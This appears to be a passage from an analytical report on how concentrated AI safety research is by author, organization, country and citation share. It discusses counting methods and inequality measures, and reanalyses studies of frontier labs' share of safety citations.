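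Fractional counting comes closer to measuring contribution, but the result depends on whether credit is divided by organization or by author. In *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, Waltman and van Eck (2015) give the example of a paper with nine authors from one organization and one from another. Dividing credit equally between the organizations gives each half, while dividing it by author gives 0.9 and 0.1, which Waltman and van Eck think is usually more accurate. They also argue that whole counting distorts comparisons between fields because it favours those with a lot of collaboration, which is a good reason to avoid it when comparing AI safety with other fields.

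Primary attribution requires a judgement about who led the work, and it can hide the organization that supplied the supervision, model or computing power. The 2026 conference tracker, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, applies primary attribution fairly strictly to companies, so a single DeepMind author among university researchers does not make a paper DeepMind's. It is deliberately laxer with other organizations, and credits fellowship programmes even when they appear only in a paper's acknowledgements. The ranking of the top organizations changes when the tracker counts every affiliation instead.

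Other studies of AI safety assign credit differently. Riedel and Deibel split each paper equally among its organizations, and generally counted an organization if it employed an author or if the paper acknowledged its funding, so their totals combine authorship and funding. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* divides papers and citations among authors, which reduced its counts by about two fifths. For individual researchers, *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), a study of how scientists learn from one another, divides each article's citations by its number of authors before calculating a Gini coefficient.

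Researchers often don't explain their choice of counting method. In *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970–2018*, Gauffriau (2020) found 32 methods and cites her earlier finding that the choice could affect the results of two thirds of 99 sampled studies. Two figures for an organization's share of AI safety research are comparable only if each is reported with its counting method.

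### Uncited work and sample size

Leaving out uncited papers or authors can change the Gini more than any real trend does. If z is the fraction of holders with nothing, then

Gini with zeros = z + (1 − z) × Gini without zeros

If the ten invented authors' numbers are treated as citation counts, adding twenty authors with no citations raises the Gini from 0.43 to 0.81 but leaves the top-3 share and the HHI unchanged.

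Including or excluding uncited articles can reverse a trend in concentration. In *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023) examined the citations made by articles published in each year from 1980 to 2020. The Gini rose by 4 to 7 percent over the period when they excluded uncited articles and fell by 5 to 8 percent when they included them. As the literature grew, more articles received a first citation and moved from the uncited group to the bottom of the cited group. This made the cited group more unequal but the full set of articles more equal. Kozlowski and colleagues argue for including uncited articles because they are part of the scholarly record.

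Chance also produces inequality when citations are scarce. If citations were distributed at random among thousands of papers of equal merit, an average of half a citation per paper would give a Gini of about 0.67, because most papers would get none. An average of ten would give about 0.18. The difference comes entirely from the average number of citations. A measured Gini therefore means little without comparison to a random distribution like this one, called a null model.

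Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, simulated citations to articles from 1996 to 2014. They used the true totals of articles and citations for each year but kept the pattern of inequality fixed, so that an article in the top 1 percent was always 64 times as likely to attract a citation as one in the bottom 70 percent. The Gini and the HHI still drifted downwards as the totals grew. To correct this bias, they draw random samples with the same number of articles and citations for every year or field, and calculate the measures on those samples. They expect the same bias in other cases where a few rewards go to a large population, including research grants.

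Small samples can instead understate top shares. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, show that with heavy tails, the share of the top 1 percent in a sample tends to be too low and to rise as the sample grows. For example, a random sample of one in ten of Lotka's chemists would miss Abderhalden, the most prolific, nine times out of ten. A corpus that expands from one edition to the next can therefore suggest that concentration at the top is growing when it is not.

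### Time, names and mergers

Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so total counts favour labs that published earlier. At ten citations a year, a six-year-old paper has 60 and a two-year-old paper has 20. Riedel and Deibel therefore did not compare citations across years, and they could not correct for age because their Google Scholar data did not date the citations. Publication dates can also be misleading. Riedel and Deibel redated preprints when they were formally published, so one paper that had been available since at least 2017 counted as new in 2020.

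The usual correction for a paper's age is a citation window, which counts only the citations from, for example, the first two years after publication. In a growing field this favours newer papers, because more people can cite them. At the large machine learning conferences, many times more safety papers could cite a 2024 safety paper within two years than could cite one from 2019. Kozlowski and colleagues adjust for this by giving each citation less weight in years with more citations overall.

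Errors in matching names to people can look like real changes in concentration. If a database treats the top author in the invented field as two people with 15 papers each, perhaps because she sometimes uses a middle initial, the effective number rises from 5.9 to 8.0, nearly as much as it rose when the twenty newcomers were added. Treating two people with the same name as one lowers the number, and this error is especially likely with common surnames and initials.

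Calculations of concentration have to account for organizations that merge or change their names. Google combined DeepMind with its Google Brain team in 2023. When holders with shares a and b merge, the HHI rises by 2ab, even though the same people may be writing the same papers. Whether that rise counts as concentration depends on the question. It does if the concern is that one management now decides what both teams publish. A name change, such as Open Philanthropy's to Coefficient Giving, should have no effect, but a program that matches exact names in acknowledgements would count the old and new names as two funders.

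Studies also need a rule for counting researchers with two employers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* assigns each author one affiliation, giving priority to the eleven companies and universities it covers. Someone who works at both a listed company and an unlisted university counts only toward the company. The study got most of its data from OpenAlex, an open database, but found no Anthropic papers there. It had to take them from the company's website, because using OpenAlex alone would have put Anthropic's share at zero.

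### Which measure answers which question

Kim and colleagues recommend choosing a measure based on which part of the distribution matters. For concentration among a few very highly cited papers, they suggest the HHI or the percentage of papers that together receive 20 percent of the citations. For the long tail, they suggest the percentage of papers with any citations or the percentage that together receive 80 percent of them. They find the Gini coefficient less useful for either purpose because it averages the two.

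| Question | Suitable measure |
| --- | --- |
| How much of the work or money comes from the largest source? | Top-1 share |
| How many comparable centres does the field have? | Effective number |
| How unequal are all the people taking part? | Gini, with a stated rule for zeros and samples of equal size |
| Do a few papers receive most of the attention? | HHI, or the percentage of papers that receive 20% of citations |
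| How often does an organization take part? | Whole counting |
| How much of the writing did its people do? | Fractional counting by author |
| How often did it lead? | Primary attribution |

The top-1 share is the natural measure of dependence on a single donor, and the Gini coefficient can be badly misleading for this purpose. Suppose one foundation pays 60 percent of a field's costs and four others pay 10 percent each. The Gini is 0.4. If 95 people then give a few dollars each, it rises to about 0.97, but the field depends on the foundation as much as before.

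## How papers are spread across authors and organizations

In 2022 a handful of people wrote a large part of the most theoretical alignment research. The big machine learning conferences now accept hundreds of safety papers a year, and no safety organization has led more than about 2 percent of them. These findings come from different years and very different kinds of writing.

### Authors in 2022

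The most detailed author counts are those of Kirchner and colleagues, for alignment articles posted on the Alignment Forum and arXiv up to March 2022. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, and an algorithm to sort the articles into five clusters by similarity. They named the clusters afterwards, partly by looking at who wrote the articles, and listed the five most prolific authors in each. Dividing those authors' counts by the size of the cluster gives these shares:

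| Cluster | Articles | Most prolific author | Top five authors, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment foundations (concepts and formal theory) | 988 | 154 (16%) | 444 (45%) |
| Agent alignment (systems that act in an environment) | 567 | 55 (10%) | 163 (29%) |
| Value alignment (learning human preferences) | 670 | 54 (8%) | 165 (25%) |
| AI governance | 383 | 21 (5%) | 70 (18%) |
| Tool alignment (systems such as language models) | 593 | 20 (3%) | 75 (13%) |

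The last column is an upper bound because it counts an article twice if two of the five leading authors wrote it together. The true share lies between the last two columns. For alignment foundations it is probably close to 45 percent, since theoretical work mostly appeared on the forum, where articles usually have one or a few authors. For agent alignment it could be well below 29 percent. Most of that research appeared on arXiv, where author lists are longer, and four of the five leading authors (Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell) were professors at Berkeley who could easily write together.

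The percentages are approximate for three other reasons. The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, more than the 2,845 articles in the two sources. Many forum users could not list co-authors until 2019, so some joint posts are probably credited to only one person. Sorting by text may also group one author's writings into a single cluster, because people reuse their own vocabulary, which would raise the top shares.

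Stuart Armstrong, who worked for many years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is among the top five in four of the clusters. Each article belongs to a single cluster, so his counts add up to 239 articles, about 7 percent of the total. Across both sources, six researchers had written more than 60 articles each, and most had written fewer than five.

Kirchner and colleagues also calculated the Gini coefficient of articles per researcher for each cluster. They singled out alignment foundations, where a few people wrote a disproportionate number of the articles.

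The format explains some of this. Riedel and Deibel point out that a typical blog post contains less research than a typical paper, but a count of articles treats them as equal. Someone who posts an idea every two weeks will therefore look far more productive than someone who spends a year on one experiment. The 45 percent is good evidence that a few people did most of the writing in alignment theory, but weaker evidence of how much of the research they did.

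It also describes theoretical research, which conference data barely cover. Agent foundations, the nearest category in the 2026 conference tracker, has 27 of the tracker's 2,328 safety papers. The conference figures therefore wouldn't show whether theory is still as concentrated as it was in 2022.

Roytburg and Miller's corpus of safety and ethics papers from 2020 to 2025 gives a rough idea of how recent papers are spread across authors. Of the 20,690 people who wrote its 6,442 papers, 16,126 (78 percent) have only one paper in it, compared with the 61 percent that Lotka's law predicts. However, the corpus covers less than six full years, and many of its authors must be newcomers. An author with one safety paper may also have published dozens on other subjects. The 78 percent mostly reflects how many people pass through the field and doesn't show how much the leading authors write.

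### Which organizations lead

In Riedel and Deibel's 2020 database, the largest contributors to technical safety research were the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI. The 17 safety organizations listed in the database contributed to 73 of its 92 conventionally published technical papers from 2019 (79 percent) and 50 of its 82 from 2020 (61 percent).

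Both percentages are almost certainly too high, because Riedel and Deibel could ask the listed organizations for their papers but had no such source for everyone else. A machine learning researcher commented that the database included AugMix, a paper on making image classifiers more robust, but lacked another robustness paper from the same year with the same first author and four times as many citations. He wrote that the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. Riedel agreed that the database was biased, but thought the bias favoured safety organizations, especially small ones, because they tended to answer his emails.

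The conference tracker has newer counts and starts from the papers instead of the organizations. Under primary attribution, MATS comes first with 48 papers, then the Montreal AI institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Counting every affiliation instead puts frontier labs in the top places, with Google DeepMind on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

The order changes because researchers at frontier labs often join or supervise projects led by people elsewhere. Google DeepMind led only about two fifths of the papers its researchers helped write.

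The tracker exaggerates the change somewhat because it applies a laxer rule to organizations other than companies. Its makers acknowledge that Mila was credited with leading some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored. A uniform rule would either lower Mila's total or raise the companies' totals. MATS is unusual among the leading organizations because it brings together trainees and mentors from many places, so its 48 papers probably reflect many research agendas.

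The leading organizations account for small shares of all safety papers, whether counted by papers they led or papers they appear on. Of the about 2,300 papers whose full text the tracker's makers obtained, MATS led about 2 percent and Google DeepMind appears on about 5 percent. The three frontier labs together appear on at most 10 percent, and the share is lower if some papers have authors from two of them.

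The shares are much larger among the roughly 600 papers linked to a safety organization or funder on the tracker's list. Google DeepMind appears on about 18 percent of those, and the three labs together appear on up to 39 percent. A few labs therefore dominate if AI safety is defined as a community of dedicated organizations, but there is hardly any concentration if it is defined as a research topic.

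The tracker cannot show whether MATS or Google DeepMind is ahead of the large universities, because it searches only for organizations on its list. ETO ranks universities and companies together, using a much broader corpus. Carnegie Mellon has the most articles in that corpus for 2019 to 2024, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. ETO's country figures imply a total of about 56,000 articles, so Carnegie Mellon has about 1 percent and the top ten organizations together have at most 8 percent. A different top ten has at most 18 percent of the most cited articles.

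The ten companies with the most articles in ETO's corpus include IBM, Tencent and the car-parts maker Robert Bosch, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. This is partly because ETO's definition of AI safety is broad, and probably also because scholarly databases handle papers on company websites poorly.

Companies have a much larger share of the papers in a corpus built around selected institutions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* divides credit for each paper among its authors. By that count, the selected companies wrote 255 papers on safety and reliability and the selected universities wrote 438, which gives the companies 37 percent of the total.

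### The same change of order in AI bias research

Research on bias in AI, a neighbouring field, offers a check on whether companies generally take part in more research than they lead. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) covers 692 papers on the subject, most published since 2015. It counts institutions first by all authors' affiliations and then by first authors' affiliations only.

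In general fairness research, the largest of the study's five areas, Google ranked first among the leading institutions when all authors were counted, with 18.6 percent of contributions. When only first authors were counted, its share fell to 9.6 percent, behind Carnegie Mellon and Cornell. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that corporate labs collaborate a great deal while universities more often lead. The conference tracker shows a similar pattern for AI safety, although first authorship is a cruder sign of leadership than the tracker's judgement of each paper.

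Their other piece of evidence is the Gini coefficient across institutions, which was 0.59 for all authors and 0.39 for first authors. They take this to mean that leadership is more widely spread than participation. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the second calculation includes only 369 of the 703 institutions in the first, leaving out those that had authors on papers but no first authors.

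Putting them back in as zeros, with the formula for adding holders who have nothing, gives

334/703 + (369/703) × 0.39 ≈ 0.68

When both calculations include the same institutions, leading papers is distributed more unequally than taking part in them, as expected if nearly half of the institutions never lead. Google's lower share among first authors is informative about which institutions are at the top, but it does not show that leadership is widely spread.

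### The falling share of safety organizations

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three machine learning conferences had a link to an organization or funder on the tracker's list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. The number of linked papers grew thirtyfold, but their share fell from 56 percent to 16 percent because the number of papers without a link grew faster, from four to 804.

The nine papers from 2019 are too few to serve as a baseline. If two of the five with a link had lacked one, that year's share would have been 33 percent. The tracker's totals allow a better comparison. About 600 papers from all years had a link, so roughly 450 of them must date from 2019 to 2025, when the conferences accepted 1,329 safety papers. The share was therefore about a third over those seven years and about half that in 2026.

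The tracker's makers call these counts a lower bound. They searched the affiliations on each paper's first page and the first part of its acknowledgements for names on their own list, and they estimate that they missed about 10 percent of affiliations. Missed links are unlikely to account for the whole fall, because the makers would need to have missed more than half of the 2026 links for that year's share to be a third. But a fixed list is more likely to lack new organizations, so they may have missed more links in recent years than in early ones, and the true fall could be smaller.

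The mix of papers may also have changed. The tracker's makers warn that their definition includes narrow topics with only a vague connection to realistic AI risks. If more of these papers have appeared since 2023, perhaps because "safety" and "alignment" have become common words in machine learning, safety organizations' share of the total would fall even if their share of the research they care most about did not. The tracker scores each paper on how centrally it addresses safety, so repeating the count for the highest-scoring papers would test this.

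Much of safety organizations' work also doesn't appear at conferences. Only nine of the tracker's 2,328 papers are about AI control, which looks for ways to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to get around its safeguards, although Redwood Research and others have published a good deal on it elsewhere.

Riedel and Deibel's figures for 2019 and 2020 also show a falling share, but their 2020 data were probably incomplete. The tracker is much better evidence, at least for the large conferences. Most safety papers at those conferences now come from people with no visible link to the organizations that specialize in safety.

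### Who connects safety with ethics

A field can have many authors and still depend on a few of them to connect its parts. Roytburg and Miller looked for such authors in a co-authorship network. If Ana and Chen have each written a paper with Ben but not with each other, the shortest path between them runs through Ben. An author who lies on many such paths is a potential broker between groups.

The network has 4,564 people because it excludes everyone with only one paper in the corpus. Authors count as safety, ethics or mixed according to the keywords in their papers. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors.

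People with many co-authors lie on many paths in any network, which may partly explain this high degree of dependence. Roytburg and Miller therefore compared the result with two null models, each run 1,000 times. One kept the network as it was and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among authors. The other kept each author's number of co-authors but randomized who worked with whom.

| Network | Paths through the top 1% of authors | Paths through the top 5% of authors |
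| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Labels shuffled | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Co-authors randomized | 38.3% | 77.0% |

The top 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the paths. They would lie on 38.3 percent even if authors chose their co-authors at random, because they have so many co-authors. The actual pattern of collaboration adds about 15 points, but it does so for any two groups of authors. Only the last five points are related to the divide between safety and ethics, a difference that is small but statistically significant.

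Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5 percent of papers are responsible for more than 85 percent of bridging connections. "Papers" seems to be a slip for "authors", because the matching figure in their table, 88.1 percent, is for 5 percent of authors. That figure concerns shortest paths, which can run through several people who have never discussed ethics or safety with one another.

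They also call the connections fragile. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1 percent fell to zero in the real network and in both null models, probably because the top 1 percent is only about 46 people and all of them were removed. For the top 5 percent, the same removal lowered the share from 88.1 to 81.8 percent in the real network, and from 77.0 to 44.2 percent in the network with randomized co-authors. On this measure, the real network's connections decayed less than the random network's, contrary to their claim that they decay much faster.

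Their evidence that safety and ethics researchers mostly work separately is stronger, though it has a gap. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. The share is 73.5 percent for safety authors and 68.2 percent for ethics authors. These three numbers fit together exactly if the calculation covers only authors with a pure safety or pure ethics label. Mixed authors make up 51 percent of the network and are the most likely to work with both sides, so leaving them out would make the divide look wider than it is.

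The separation between safety and ethics authors looks milder when measured by the distances between them. Of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 percent are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled. The figure is 23.6 percent for pairs of safety authors and 15.0 percent for pairs of ethics authors. On this measure, ethics authors are slightly further from one another than from safety authors, and safety authors are the more tightly connected group.

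Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the divide between AI safety and AI ethics by having a language model score the content of 3,536 papers from the two fields. The scores measured how far each paper engages with the other field and combines the two fields' concerns. They found that 95.4 percent of the papers do not engage with the other field, and only 59 papers both engage with it and try to build common ground. The study supports the view that few papers connect safety with ethics, but it cannot show that the number is unusually low, because it has no comparable figure for another pair of neighbouring fields and most papers on any specialized subject probably ignore neighbouring ones.

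### Countries

Authorship is more concentrated by country than by organization, as expected given that there are far fewer countries than universities. In ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, 21 percent of AI safety articles have an author at an American organization and 12 percent at a Chinese one. Germany follows with 5 percent, and Britain and India with 4 percent each. Among highly cited articles, the American share rises to 30 percent, the Chinese share to 16 percent and the British share to 6 percent.

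All of these shares are probably too low, because some articles in the corpus have no information about where their authors work. The ratio between countries is more reliable. The United States has about 1.8 times as many articles as China, both overall and among the highly cited ones. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, since ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese.

In ETO's previous edition, which covered 2018 to 2023, the United States had 30 percent of all articles and 44 percent of highly cited ones. ETO revised its data on authors' affiliations between the two editions, so the lower figures in the new one are not evidence of a sudden American decline. Growth within the new edition is a better guide. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of articles grew by 66 percent for the United States, 365 percent for China and 1,481 percent for India, which started from a much smaller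 base.

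## What share of citations goes to the frontier labs

At the large machine learning conferences, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together appear on at most a tenth of safety papers. They seem to receive a far larger share of citations. The main evidence comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025), which compared five companies with six American universities. The companies received about 60 percent of the eleven institutions' citations for generative AI papers and roughly two thirds of their citations for safety papers. Nobody seems to have measured the labs' share of citations across all AI safety research.

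### How Strauss and colleagues counted

The companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities are Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. They added research from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites to fill gaps in OpenAlex, which brought the total to 9,439 papers. They then used keywords, followed by a language model, to identify 1,178 of these as "safety and reliability" research, a broad category that includes privacy, policy and bias as well as alignment.

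The citation counts come from Google Scholar and are split fractionally among each paper's authors. The totals exclude the shares of authors outside the eleven institutions.

Their "Google DeepMind" category covers all of Google. They also counted nearly everything on OpenAI's and Anthropic's research pages as generative AI research, while papers from the other nine institutions had to match a search term.

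### Citations to all generative AI research

These are the results for generative AI as a whole, including safety:

| Institution | Papers | Citations | Share of citations | Citations per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 35% | 72 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 10% | 24 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 9% | 278 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 9% | 19 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 13,010 | 7% | 30 |
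| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 6% | 196 |
| MIT | 607 | 12,276 | 6% | 20 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 6% | 32 |
| Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 5% | 23 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 4% | 131 |
| New York University | 411 | 7,136 | 4% | 17 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 60% | 78 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 40% | 22 |

The companies have 30 percent of the papers and 60 percent of the citations. Google has 35 percent of the citations, more than the four most cited universities combined. Without Google, the other four companies would have only 39 percent of the remaining citations. The effective number of institutions is 7.6 for papers and 5.9 for citations, out of a possible eleven.

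The companies wrote less than a third of the papers in Strauss and colleagues' sample, which doesn't support the study's introductory claim that corporations carry out the "vast preponderance of AI research today". The companies' papers do attract far more citations each, a pattern found in AI research generally.

Another of the study's tables is easy to misread. With credit divided among authors, it lists 255 company papers and 438 university papers on safety, and 1,272 company papers and 3,140 university papers for "all generative AI". The larger figures appear to exclude the safety papers, because adding the two sets gives exactly the totals above, 1,527 and 3,578. The counts before dividing credit also add up this way, with 1,178 safety papers and 8,261 others making 9,439. Safety therefore accounts for about a sixth of the companies' research, not the fifth that dividing 255 by 1,272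 would suggest.

### Citations to safety papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* gives safety citations only in a bar chart. Each bar has up to eight segments, one per topic, and the working-paper version has a number on every segment with at least 150 citations. These numbers add up to about 29,500 citations. Which bar each number belongs to was inferred from the order of the numbers, and this matching is fairly secure for the three frontier labs but less so for Microsoft and Meta. The resulting order of Anthropic, OpenAI, then Google DeepMind agrees with the study's text.

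| Institution | Safety citations on the chart | Share | Share with one missing OpenAI paper added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 6,764 | 23% | 16% |
| OpenAI | 5,519 | 19% | 44% |
| Google DeepMind | 5,343 | 18% | 13% |
| Microsoft and Meta | 1,982 | 7% | 5% |
| Six universities | 9,898 | 34% | 23% |

On these figures, the five companies have about 66 percent of the safety citations, and the three frontier labs have 60 percent. The companies' true share could be anywhere from 58 to 70 percent, because up to 24 segments in the companies' bars and 30 in the universities' have no numbers. Each of these segments represents at most 149 citations.

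Anthropic receives 4 percent of the citations to generative AI research and 23 percent of those to safety research. Google receives 35 percent and 18 percent, respectively. Figures for AI in general are therefore a poor guide to which lab leads in safety, even though the companies' combined share is similar in both fields.

Strauss and colleagues describe the companies as even more dominant in safety than in generative AI overall. The companies' larger share of safety citations seems to come from writing a larger share of the papers, 37 percent in safety compared with 30 percent overall. Their papers average about 77 citations each in safety and 78 overall, while the universities' papers average 23 and 22.

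### One missing paper

The sample lacks one of OpenAI's best-known papers, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how the company trained a model using people's ratings of its answers. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they report that the paper has 13,000 citations and that all its authors were at OpenAI. That is more than the total for either Microsoft's or Anthropic's generative AI research in the sample.

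Adding it modestly changes the figures for generative AI as a whole. The companies' share of citations rises from 60 to 63 percent, and OpenAI's from 9 to 15 percent. The effective number of institutions rises from 5.9 to 6.2 because OpenAI's share moves closer to Google's, so by that measure citations become slightly less concentrated, even though the companies hold a larger share.

The effect on safety citations is much larger, assuming the paper would have counted as safety research. That seems likely, since Strauss and colleagues cite it as an example of alignment work. The companies' share rises from 66 to 77 percent. OpenAI's share rises from 19 to 44 percent, moving it from second place to first, and the missing paper supplies about 70 percent of OpenAI's new total. The paper alone has more citations than the chart shows for all six universities' safety research.

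A share that changes this much with one paper is a poor measure of how many labs the field depends on. The companies have a clear majority of the sample's citations with or without that paper, but the ranking of the labs is close to arbitrary.

### The choice of eleven institutions

All these percentages are shares of the citations that eleven institutions received. The sample has no universities outside the United States, so it leaves out Tsinghua, which comes second in ETO's count of AI safety articles. It also leaves out every non-profit that specializes in safety, including Redwood Research, METR and the Center for AI Safety.

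The companies' majority depends on how many universities are listed. Adding four universities with the average number of citations would bring the companies' share below half for generative AI. For safety, it would take six, or 14 if the missing OpenAI paper is in the data. Adding companies would raise the share again.

A rough calculation gives some idea of the labs' share of the whole field. If the labs write a fraction p of all safety papers, and their papers receive k times as many citations as everyone else's, then

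labs' share of citations = (p × k) / (p × k + 1 − p)

The conference data suggest that p is at most about 10 percent. In the eleven-institution sample, k is about 3.4 for safety papers, or 5.6 with the missing paper. If p is 10 percent, the labs have 27 percent of the field's citations with the first value of k and 38 percent with the second. But the six universities in the sample are among the strongest in AI, and papers from elsewhere probably receive fewer citations than theirs. If k were 10 for the field as a whole, the labs would have 53 percent.

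A share between a quarter and a half therefore seems plausible, but this is little better than a guess, because the two inputs come from corpora with different definitions of safety and the conference data omit much of what the labs publish.

The citation counts are also getting old. A peer-reviewed version of *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* appeared in *IEEE Access* in 2026 but covers the same papers up to March 2025. Three quarters of the safety papers in the conference tracker are from 2025 and 2026, so most of their citations came too late for the study.

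### Papers in the top 1 percent

Companies might receive more citations because they work on popular topics. Strauss and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression. It estimated how the odds of a paper being among the most cited 1 percent varied with three factors at once: the paper's topic, whether it came from a company or a university, and the combination of the two.

They report that the probability of reaching the top 1 percent is at most 1 or 2 percent for a university paper and about 9 percent for a company paper, and that the odds are 4.5 times as high for the company paper. These figures are consistent if the probability for a university paper is about 2 percent.

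If "top 1 percent" refers to the study's own sample, the 9 percent figure cannot describe company papers in general. The top 1 percent would be about 94 papers, and even if companies had written all of them, they would make up only 3.7 percent of the 2,540 company papers. The figure probably applies to particular topics, where it may be based on very few papers.

The regression suggests that topic alone doesn't explain the companies' lead, but it doesn't adjust for the age of the papers, and it treats papers with no citation count as having zero citations. The sample includes an early web version of the missing OpenAI paper without a citation count, so one of the field's most cited works probably entered the regression as uncited.

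### Why company publications are hard to count

That web version shows how citations to company research get lost. OpenAI published the work on its website as *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which is not the paper's title. Strauss and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing titles, then looked up citations by title in Google Scholar. They ended up with the web page, which had no citation count, and without the paper, which had 13,000 citations.

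The same thing can happen on a smaller scale whenever a lab releases one piece of work in several forms. Suppose a lab posts a result on its website, then uploads a preprint, and later presents the work at a conference under a new title. If other researchers cite the web page 300 times, the preprint 500 times and the conference paper 200 times, an analyst who counts only the conference paper's citations records a fifth of the total. University papers also change titles, but they less often begin as web pages that the usual databases ignore.

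Title searches can also overstate citation counts. Strauss and colleagues took the first relevant result in Google Scholar and accepted approximate matches where necessary, so a blog post could be credited with the citations of a paper with a similar name. They don't report how often this happened. In the final dataset, 43 papers had no citation count, and 92 had no abstract, which makes it harder to tell whether those 92 are about safety.

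Lists compiled by hand have gaps too. Strauss and colleagues took part of their OpenAI and Anthropic data from Delaney and colleagues, whose survey of company research missed some of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers, according to a reader. That gap didn't affect the data Strauss and colleagues used for Google, because they took those papers from OpenAlex. They did not collect papers from Meta's website, and they expect this to make the companies' influence look smaller than it is.

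On balance the known errors probably understate the companies' share. The largest one certainly does.

### What a citation to a lab's paper may record

Researchers cite papers for different reasons. A team that trains a model on human feedback may cite OpenAI's 2022 paper because it uses that paper's method. A team that tries to make Claude or GPT produce forbidden answers will usually cite the report that describes the model. Others may cite a lab's paper because its argument persuaded them, because they think it is wrong, or because reviewers expect it in the introduction.

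Some of these citations reflect more dependence on the labs than others. Researchers can keep using a published method even if the company that invented it closes, but those who test a company's model need continued access to it unless the company has released the weights. Neither group has to agree with the company about which risks matter, so the total number of citations is a better measure of how widely people use the labs' work than of how far they accept the labs' views.

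*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that tools explain part of the growing preference for citing industry-funded AI papers. Its example is the paper that introduced PyTorch, a programming library from Meta. Researchers cite that paper when they use the library. Safety benchmarks can gain citations in a similar way, when researchers report scores on them.

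Strauss and colleagues exclude OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks when it is released. This removes some citations that only identify a model, though other papers that introduce models may remain in the data.

Many citations are probably made in passing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) collected 576 papers that cited at least one of four works on value alignment, discarded those that used the term only in a cursory way, and kept 94 for close reading. Limited time also affected the size of the sample, so the other 482 were not all superficial, but the researchers clearly didn't regard a citation as proof that a paper was about value alignment.

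Most citations to a famous safety paper may come from outside AI safety. Even if all 2,328 safety papers in the conference tracker cited OpenAI's 2022 paper, they would account for only 18 percent of its 13,000 citations. Many of the rest probably come from people who build or study language models for other reasons. The 66 percent is therefore the companies' share of all citations to the eleven institutions' safety papers, which may differ from their share of citations by safety researchers.

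Citation counts are also a poor measure of who originated an idea. Strauss and colleagues note that universities often establish the basic concepts that companies later refine and apply. In their summary of the study, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), they add that they did not separate theoretical from applied research. If a university group proposes a training method and a company shows that it works on a large model, later authors may cite only the company.

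### Who cites whom

No published study appears to measure how often AI safety researchers at labs, universities and non-profits cite one another, or how often the labs cite themselves. Without such data, we can't tell whether the labs' share of citations comes mostly from their own papers or from researchers elsewhere.

Suppose safety papers contain 1,000 citations, 300 made by lab researchers and 700 by everyone else, and 600 of the 1,000 go to labs. Both groups might direct 60 percent of their citations to labs. Or lab researchers might direct 90 percent to labs and everyone else about 47 percent. The labs receive 600 citations in both cases, but in the second, outsiders rely on them much less and a larger share of the citations to labs comes from lab researchers.

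The nearest evidence concerns AI research in general. Gnewuch and colleagues studied citations between 2018 and 2022 among about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, grouping the papers by whether they had industry funding, other funding or no recorded funding. Industry-funded papers gave a larger share of their citations to other industry-funded papers, 2 percentage points above the average for the three groups.

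The other two groups favoured their own kind of paper even more strongly, so what Gnewuch and colleagues describe as growing insularity looks unremarkable in their own comparison.

The study by Gnewuch and colleagues is also weak evidence about labs. They identify funding from acknowledgements, so a paper written entirely inside a company could count as unfunded, and they note that OpenAI publishes mostly outside conferences.

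Two studies of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics are relevant to this question, but neither compares labs with other organizations. Roytburg and Miller measured who writes papers together, and people often cite researchers they have never worked with. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored engagement on a four-point scale, where a paper that cites the other field only in passing scores two, so a paper with a low score may still cite the other field.

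Most of the data for a first study of citation flows already exists. An analyst could match the published lists of safety papers from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh and from the conference tracker with reference lists and authors' employers. Web publications would still have to be processed by hand.

Such a study would need a definition of self-citation. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences before the company existed. If he cites it in an Anthropic paper today, he is citing his own work but not his company's.

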